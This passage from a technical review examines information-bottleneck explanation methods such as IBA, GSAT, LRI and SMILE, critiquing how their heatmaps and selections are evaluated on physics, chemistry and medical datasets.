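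The objection is strong for a chemist who wants to know which groups of atoms cause mutations, but much weaker for a hospital that wants to know why its existing network flagged a scan. Explaining the label and explaining the network's prediction give the same answer only when the existing network relies on the pattern that determines the label.

But a network that handles fragments badly is a problem for both aims. Models with built-in explanations may also need post hoc tests, because GSAT's accuracy on the Spurious-Motif graphs suggests that it uses more of the background than its edge rankings show.

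### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with blank squares is unlike anything in an ordinary training set. If the output changes when a tile becomes blank, the tile may have contained evidence, or the network may be responding to the unfamiliar blank square itself. This ambiguity affects both removal tests and many of the explanation methods they evaluate.

Removing the highest-ranked tiles first is especially prone to error because it rewards a method for finding tiles whose removal disrupts the network, even if they contain no evidence. Schulz and colleagues therefore also test removing the lowest-ranked tiles first, which rewards a method for finding areas that are enough for the prediction. This makes the score fairer, but the network still has to process partly blank photographs.

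IBA's noise is meant to avoid the problem inside the network. Each activation keeps a plausible size, but the combination may still be implausible because independent noise removes the correlations between neighbouring positions. Schulz and colleagues also note that the mean and variance of Z do not generally match those of R, because λ depends on the image.

Remove and retrain, or ROAR, addresses the problem by training a new network on the altered images. If accuracy falls sharply when the highest-ranked pixels are deleted from every image, those pixels contained evidence that the new network could not find elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Accuracy fell much sooner for IBA, InputIBA, Grad-CAM and a method that searches for smooth masks than for guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, where it did not fall until about 70% of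 the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and the smooth masks did slightly better than the two bottleneck methods, but blurring InputIBA's heatmaps removed this difference.

One new problem with retraining is that the shape of a mask can leak information, as shown in work that Wang and colleagues cite. If a method deletes exactly the pixels of a dog, the hole is still dog-shaped, and the retrained network can learn to recognise it. One remedy is to fill each deleted pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the hole harder to detect.

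The other problem is that ROAR evaluates a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose the original network recognises cows only by the grass, and a faithful heatmap highlights the grass. If the grass is removed from the training photographs, the new network can learn to recognise the cow and still be accurate. ROAR would give the faithful heatmap a low score. It measures which parts of the data contain information that is hard to replace, so it suits explanations of the data better than explanations of one network.

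Another possible solution is to use a generator to fill the gaps with realistic content. The completed input would look more like the training data, but the result would also depend on what the generator adds. For example, if the generator fills the space under a cow with grass, it restores the pattern that the test was supposed to remove.

### How much random masking can recover

A method that learns only from masked inputs needs enough queries, even when those inputs cause no confusion. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) calculates a limit for methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which mask random parts of one input, record the output each time and fit a regression. The paper treats the explanation as a message and each masked query as one use of a noisy channel.

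Suppose k of an input's d parts matter and every combination is equally likely. Identifying the right combination takes

H = log₂ (d choose k)

bits. With T queries, each query must supply H/T bits on average. Let C be the most information about the explanation that a single query can supply. If H/T is greater than C, the probability of choosing the wrong combination approaches 1 as T grows, whatever algorithm analyses the answers. If the output is a weighted sum of the visible parts plus Gaussian noise and H/T is below C, an exhaustive search over all combinations succeeds with a probability that approaches 1.

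At finer resolution, each query has to provide much more information. Choosing 5 of 60 regions of a photograph takes about 22 bits, or 0.03 bits per query with 800 queries. Choosing the same share of 10,000 separate pixels takes about 4,100 bits, or more than 5 bits per query. In the Gaussian model, a query provides ½ log₂(1 + signal variance/noise variance) bits, so the signal's variance would have to be over a thousand times that of the noise. This comparison somewhat overstates the information needed for pixels, because the pixels of a real object are next to each other, which makes far fewer combinations plausible. Grouping pixels into regions is one way to use that knowledge.

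In a small simulation with 12 features, two of which mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed at about the predicted number of queries, while regressions modeled on LIME and KernelSHAP needed more. Karakaya and Ercetin also divided a photograph of an astronaut into more and more regions while keeping the number of queries at 300. The recovered heatmap was accurate when there were few regions and became useless as their number approached 300. But linear regression becomes unreliable anyway when it has as many unknowns as measurements, so this experiment does not isolate the limit on information. The function being explained was also just the total brightness of the face plus noise, not a trained network.

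The step from this model to real networks is the weakest part of the argument. A network's output is rarely a weighted sum of its input's parts, and Karakaya and Ercetin treat the difference as Gaussian noise. They say this gives a lower bound on the channel's capacity, but proving that an explanation is impossible to recover requires an upper bound. A query to a real network may therefore yield more information than the model allows, especially since many networks return exactly the same output when a mask is repeated.

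The limit also does not apply to IBA in its present form, because each of IBA's optimisation steps uses gradients for every value in the feature maps, whereas a masked query returns only one number. Access to the network's internals is a practical advantage here, and may be why 100 runs are enough to produce a detailed heatmap.

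## Tests on scientific and medical data

Most of the evidence so far comes from artificial graphs, reviews and everyday photographs. In physics, chemistry and medicine, experts often know part of the correct explanation before any network is trained. For example, a physics simulator records which particle left each signal in a detector, and a radiologist can draw a box around a tumour.

### Dropping points and moving them

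A point cloud is a set of positions in space, such as where particles hit a detector's sensor or where the atoms in a molecule are. The three creators of GSAT and Yunan Luo extended GSAT's approach to point clouds in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection* (Miao, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Their method, learnable randomness injection (LRI), adds noise to every point and trains a selector to reduce the noise where it harms prediction.

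The first version, LRI-Bernoulli, drops points at random as GSAT drops edges, so it tests whether a point's presence matters.

The second version, LRI-Gaussian, keeps every point but jitters its position. For each point v, the selector outputs a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ_v, which sets the size of the noise in every direction. Training minimises

cross-entropy + β Σ KL(N(0, Σ_v)‖N(0, σI)),

where N(0, σI) is default noise with the same variance σ in all directions. If the selector multiplies the variance in one direction by t, that direction adds ½(t − 1 − ln t) nats to the sum. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth of its default therefore adds 1.81 nats in one direction and 5.42 nats in all three, so the selector does best to be precise only in the directions that matter for prediction. The determinant of Σ_v measures the overall amount of noise and ranks the points, while the shape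 of the noise shows in which direction a point's position matters.

The predictor links each point to its nearest neighbours, so the links also contain information about the points' positions. LRI-Gaussian therefore recalculates the links from the jittered positions. When Miao and colleagues removed this step, the explanation AUC on one physics dataset fell from 94.7% to 67.0%.

They present both losses as bounds on the information bottleneck objective, but this is doubtful for LRI-Gaussian. Its penalty compares the noise around a point with default noise around the same point, so the prior moves with the input, as it does in InputIBA. The penalty is zero when the noise has its default size, even though the blurred position still shows roughly where the point is.

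### Four datasets and their answer keys

| Dataset | Question | Points marked as correct | Marked points per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | Did a Z boson decay into two muons? | Hits left by the two muons | 23 of 109 |
| Tau3Mu | Did a tau particle decay into three muons? | Hits left by the three muons | 5.5 of 17 |
| SynMol | Does the molecule contain both an unbranched alkane and a carbonyl group? | Atoms in those groups | 6.6 of 22 |
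| PLBind | Does a small molecule bind strongly to a protein? | Amino acids near the small molecule or touching it | 132 of 340 |

Muons are heavier relatives of the electron. The decay in Tau3Mu is so rare under current theory that detecting it would suggest new physics. Both physics datasets come from simulators, so the record of which particle left which hit is exact. But Miao and colleagues note that a network may recognise the Z decay from only one of the two muons, in which case the other muon's track is correct but unnecessary.

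SynMol uses real molecules with an invented property, and the rule that defines the property also determines the correct explanation. PLBind is the only one of the four datasets with measured labels, but its reference explanations are the least certain. Miao and colleagues marked every amino acid within 15 ångströms (1.5 nanometres) of the small molecule, along with those in recorded contact with it. The marked amino acids make up 39% of the average protein, and nobody knows how many of them affect the strength of binding.

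The table below gives explanation AUCs for three types of network (DGCNN / Point Transformer / EGNN). The last column shows the best of five competing methods for each network. Miao and colleagues chose all settings by how well the networks predicted labels on validation data, without using the answer keys, and scored explanations only for examples with a positive label.

| Dataset | LRI-Bernoulli (%) | LRI-Gaussian (%) | Best competitor (%) |
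|---|---|---|---|
| ActsTrack | 90.3 / 87.1 / 78.6 | 95.5 / 93.1 / 94.3 | 88.2 / 84.4 / 79.4 |
| Tau3Mu | 77.9 / 77.7 / 78.7 | 81.4 / 79.6 / 80.0 | 80.8 / 80.9 / 78.1 |
| SynMol | 96.0 / 91.7 / 90.6 | 99.0 / 95.4 / 97.3 | 82.0 / 87.2 / 90.0 |
| PLBind | 55.5 / 59.5 / 57.1 | 51.8 / 54.1 / 50.3 | 53.8 / 59.7 / 57.8 |

LRI-Gaussian is clearly the best method on ActsTrack and SynMol. On Tau3Mu it does about as well as methods that simply measure the network's gradients. PointMask, an earlier built-in method that also uses the information bottleneck, had an AUC of about 50% on ActsTrack with all three networks, so the bottleneck objective alone doesn't guarantee a useful ranking.

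No method ranks PLBind's amino acids well overall, but LRI-Bernoulli's top choices are much better than chance. The 15-ångström rule marks between 68% and 73% of LRI-Bernoulli's 20 highest-ranked amino acids, compared with 45% for a random ranking. Miao and colleagues infer that only part of the binding site determines the strength of binding. That is plausible, but the same scores could arise if the rule marks too many amino acids, or if the network also uses evidence from elsewhere in the protein.

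Adding LRI had little effect on how well the networks predicted. The paper's claim that LRI never degrades prediction is slightly too strong, since LRI-Bernoulli lowered the classification AUC on SynMol with all three networks, though by at most about 0.2 points.

### The direction of a track

The magnetic field in a detector bends the path of a charged particle. Moving a hit sideways changes the apparent curve far more than moving it along the path. The noise that LRI-Gaussian learns should therefore be widest along the path.

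Miao and colleagues compared the noise's widest direction with the particle's true direction of travel, which they had not used in training. The average angle between the two was 5.1° in a field of 2 tesla and 7.9° at 20 tesla. A gradient method was off by 22.9° and 36.3°, and a random guess would be off by 45°. The ratio between the narrow and wide axes of the noise also rose almost in proportion to the field strength, so someone who knew one field strength could use the ratio to estimate others.

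Noise stretched along the track is better evidence than a high AUC that the selector has learned about the geometry of the muon hits. A selector could find the hits without learning anything about their geometry, but nothing would then lead it to stretch the noise in that direction.

### A 9.1-point gain in accuracy

Medical data rarely have such an exact answer key. SMILE, the diagnostic method of Yang and colleagues, takes several kinds of data about one patient, such as a CT scan and blood tests. For each kind, a selector scores the elements and keeps the k highest, and a classifier combines what remains. After training, the selection is deterministic. The compression term uses the matrix-based entropy described earlier, and its weight is between 0.001 and 0.1 in the settings the paper lists. Yang and colleagues did not test a version without this term, so their results do not show what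 the information bottleneck contributes.

Yang and colleagues report their largest gain, 9.1 percentage points, on iCTCF, a collection of CT scans and clinical measurements from Ning, Lei and colleagues (2020), in *Open resource of clinical data from patients with pneumonia*. SMILE distinguished 202 severe cases of COVID-19 from 549 milder ones with 92.4% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for HUST-19, the model that Ning and colleagues released with the data.

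The two figures are for different tasks. HUST-19 sorted patients into three groups: controls without COVID-19, mild cases and severe cases. Its 83.3% is the accuracy for telling mild cases from the other two groups combined. Its accuracy for telling severe cases from the rest was 87.9%. Using that figure would reduce the gain to 4.5 points, although that task also includes the controls.

A closer comparison is with DMIB, a model that doesn't explain its predictions, which Fang, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic Multimodal Information Bottleneck for Multimodality Classification* (2023). DMIB's accuracy was 73.2%, 19 points below SMILE's. But SMILE reached 80.3% even when random masks replaced its selections, so about 7 of those points must come from something other than the selections, such as the encoders or training settings. The testing may also differ. Fang and colleagues set aside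 20% of patients for a final test, while Yang and colleagues report an average over five-fold cross-validation and say they picked the model with the best validation score. If they picked and scored models on the same patients, SMILE's reported accuracy is too high.

SMILE's large gain from combining CT scans with clinical measurements is another reason for caution. Its accuracy was 92.4% with both, but 66.8% without the scans and 68.9% without the measurements. Those two lower figures are below the 73.1% that would come from calling every patient mild. Such a gain is possible, but it needs independent replication.

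SMILE's gains on other datasets are smaller. On brain scans of people with and without depression, its accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 63.6% for the next best method, but two other methods had a higher AUC.

### Checks on SMILE's explanations

For breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, Yang and colleagues looked up the five highest-ranked genes or molecules of each type and cited studies linking them to the disease. Some of the links are loose, since the study cited for the gene TEX10 concerns colorectal cancer and the one for the molecule miR-520b concerns head and neck cancer. They also did not look up randomly chosen genes for comparison, and many of those would probably have a published link to cancer too.

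On iCTCF, the clinical measurements SMILE selects include the share of lymphocytes in the blood and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Yang and colleagues support these choices by citing Ning and colleagues, who compared the same measurements between patient groups in the same dataset. The agreement shows that SMILE found real differences in these data, but it isn't independent medical confirmation.

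For the CT scans, they judged by eye that the selected patches covered typical signs of COVID-19. According to *Multimodal graph attention network for COVID-19 outcome prediction*, iCTCF has no annotations of lung abnormalities, so the patches could not be compared directly with experts' marks. That work used a pretrained network to outline the abnormalities, which would allow at least an approximate check.

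Yang and colleagues also compared SMILE with LIME and SHAP, two post hoc methods, by keeping only the image regions each method highlighted and measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability. On iCTCF, the average drop was 30.2% for SMILE, 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP. SMILE has an advantage in this test because its classifier was trained on selected regions, while LIME and SHAP explained a classifier trained on whole images.

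SMILE's drop is also surprisingly large. If its classifier receives only the selected patches, removing everything else should change nothing. Perhaps the selector picks different patches when rerun on the reduced image, or the masks let through some information from the unselected patches. Either way, the highlighted patches don't fully account for the prediction.

In six of ten training runs on the depression data, the structural explanations highlighted the same region at the back of the brain, but the maps for patients and healthy people overlapped substantially. Yang and colleagues therefore do not offer the maps as biomarkers that distinguish the two groups.

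None of these checks tests for label encoding. SMILE trains its selector and classifier together, as L2X does, so the selector could signal one of the two outcomes through its choice of 20 out of 81 clinical measurements. The 12-point advantage over random masks could come from better evidence, from this signalling, or from both.

### Whether explanation costs accuracy

Yang and colleagues argue that SMILE has no intrinsic trade-off between explanation and accuracy. They build on the result of Kawaguchi and colleagues to bound the gap between training error and error on new data, which they say grows roughly as

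√((Σ I(S_m;X_m) + 1) / N),

where S_m is the part selected from data type m and N is the number of training examples. Selecting less information lowers the bound.

The bound does not support the conclusion, because a small gap between performance on old and new patients is compatible with poor accuracy. If the selector discards everything, the information term is zero and the classifier does equally badly on both groups. The bound also doesn't account for the diagnostic evidence lost when the selector discards part of the input.

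The derivation also omits the other term in Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound, which measures how much information the network contains about its training set. SMILE learns its selectors and encoders from the same patients as its classifier, so the derivation should include this term.

Even without it, the bound is too loose to be useful here. Ignoring constants, it falls below 1, the largest possible error rate, only if the selections carry fewer than about N units of information. iCTCF has about 600 training patients, while 30 CT patches of 70 × 70 pixels contain 147,000 pixel values.

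SMILE's compression term also assumes that the encoders lose no information. The breast cancer encoder turns 1,000 gene measurements into 500 numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero and randomly drops half during training, so its output generally doesn't contain enough information to recover the original measurements.

Experiments therefore provide the best evidence about a trade-off. For glaucoma, Yang and colleagues added SMILE to two existing networks that otherwise received whole images. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, rose from 65.4% to 69.2% for one network and from 70.1% to 72.4% for the other. These results suggest that selection need not reduce accuracy, though the dataset has only 100 patients.

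### Heatmaps of X-rays, CT scans and blood cells

Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) applied information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which adds noise inside a trained network, to chest X-rays in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. Because IBA keeps only enough evidence for the prediction, it may highlight one diseased area and ignore another. Their Inverse IBA instead looks for the smallest set of features whose removal destroys the prediction, which should reveal every area with evidence. Multi-layer IBA produces sharper maps by keeping only the areas that stand out at several depths of the network.

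They compared the maps with boxes that experts drew around abnormalities in the NIH ChestX-ray8 dataset. BrixIA is a set of COVID-19 X-rays in which each of six lung regions has a severity score from 0 to 3. A segmentation network supplied the outlines of the lungs in these X-rays. The table gives the average intersection over union, which is 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | NIH boxes | BrixIA regions with a score of 3 |
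|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.077 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.140 |
| Plain gradients | 0.114 | 0.052 |
| IBA | 0.114 | 0.222 |
| Inverse IBA | 0.088 | 0.243 |
| Multi-layer IBA | 0.189 | 0.257 |

The bottleneck methods do best on BrixIA, but the overlap is low throughout. Some of the mismatch may be harmless. For one patient with an enlarged heart, Multi-layer IBA highlighted only the corners of the expert's box, which contains the whole heart. A network can estimate the size of a heart from its edges.

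Khakzar and colleagues also compared two networks trained with different weights on rare diagnoses. The networks had almost equal classification AUCs, 0.790 and 0.788, but the average overlap of their Inverse IBA maps with the boxes was 0.024 and 0.065, respectively. Equally accurate networks can thus differ in what they use, although both networks' maps lie mostly outside the boxes or cover only a small part of them.

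In *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021) asked four physicians to judge heatmaps of 30 lung CT scans. The physicians preferred IBA to Grad-CAM in most cases and usually found that it located the disease satisfactorily. But the network being explained was only 73.9% accurate on a dataset in which 77% of scans show COVID-19. The physicians judged whether the maps made medical sense, not whether they explained the network's frequent mistakes. Demir and colleagues add that IBA tends to mark too small an area.

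A later evaluation was less favourable. In *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (2023), Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues studied networks that identify types of leukaemia from hundreds of blood cells per patient. They compared the results of IBA, InputIBA and two other methods with one expert's marks on a small number of cells. The results of all four methods matched the expert's marks on the first two cells illustrated, but only sometimes on the others.

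No method was consistently best in the removal tests either. Grad-CAM did best on one dataset, while on the other the best methods depended on the test. The expert's marks are also an uncertain standard, because the network predicts genetic subtypes that specialists find hard to recognise from a cell's appearance. When a heatmap differs from the expert's marks, the heatmap may be wrong, or the network may be using a feature that the expert missed.

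### Other hospitals and instruments

A heatmap can highlight the expected organ even when the network relies on something other than the disease. Suppose one hospital scans its severe patients on a different machine, which leaves a faint texture in the images. Patches over a diseased lung then contain both the disease and the texture, so an explanation that highlights them looks correct whichever one the network uses. Scans from a hospital that uses the same machine for all its patients could show which one it is. None of these medical papers reports results for its explanations on scans from a hospital or scanner that was absent from training.

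Predictions can get worse on new patients. When Ning and colleagues tested HUST-19 on a second group of 351 people, its AUC fell from 0.921 to 0.860 for mild cases and from 0.931 to 0.884 for severe ones. Yang and colleagues report no such test for SMILE on this dataset.

LRI has undergone a limited version of this test. Miao and colleagues trained networks on collisions with 10 particle tracks and tested them on more crowded ones. With 50 tracks, the classification AUC was 86.0% for ordinary training and about 90% for both versions of LRI. However, they chose between models using collisions with 30 tracks, so the selection already favored models that did well on more crowded collisions than those in training. The training and test data also came from the same simulator. Physicists train on simulated collisions because real ones have no labels, and one reason they want explanations is to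 check that a network hasn't learned a quirk of the simulator. Testing that would require data from a different simulator or a real detector.
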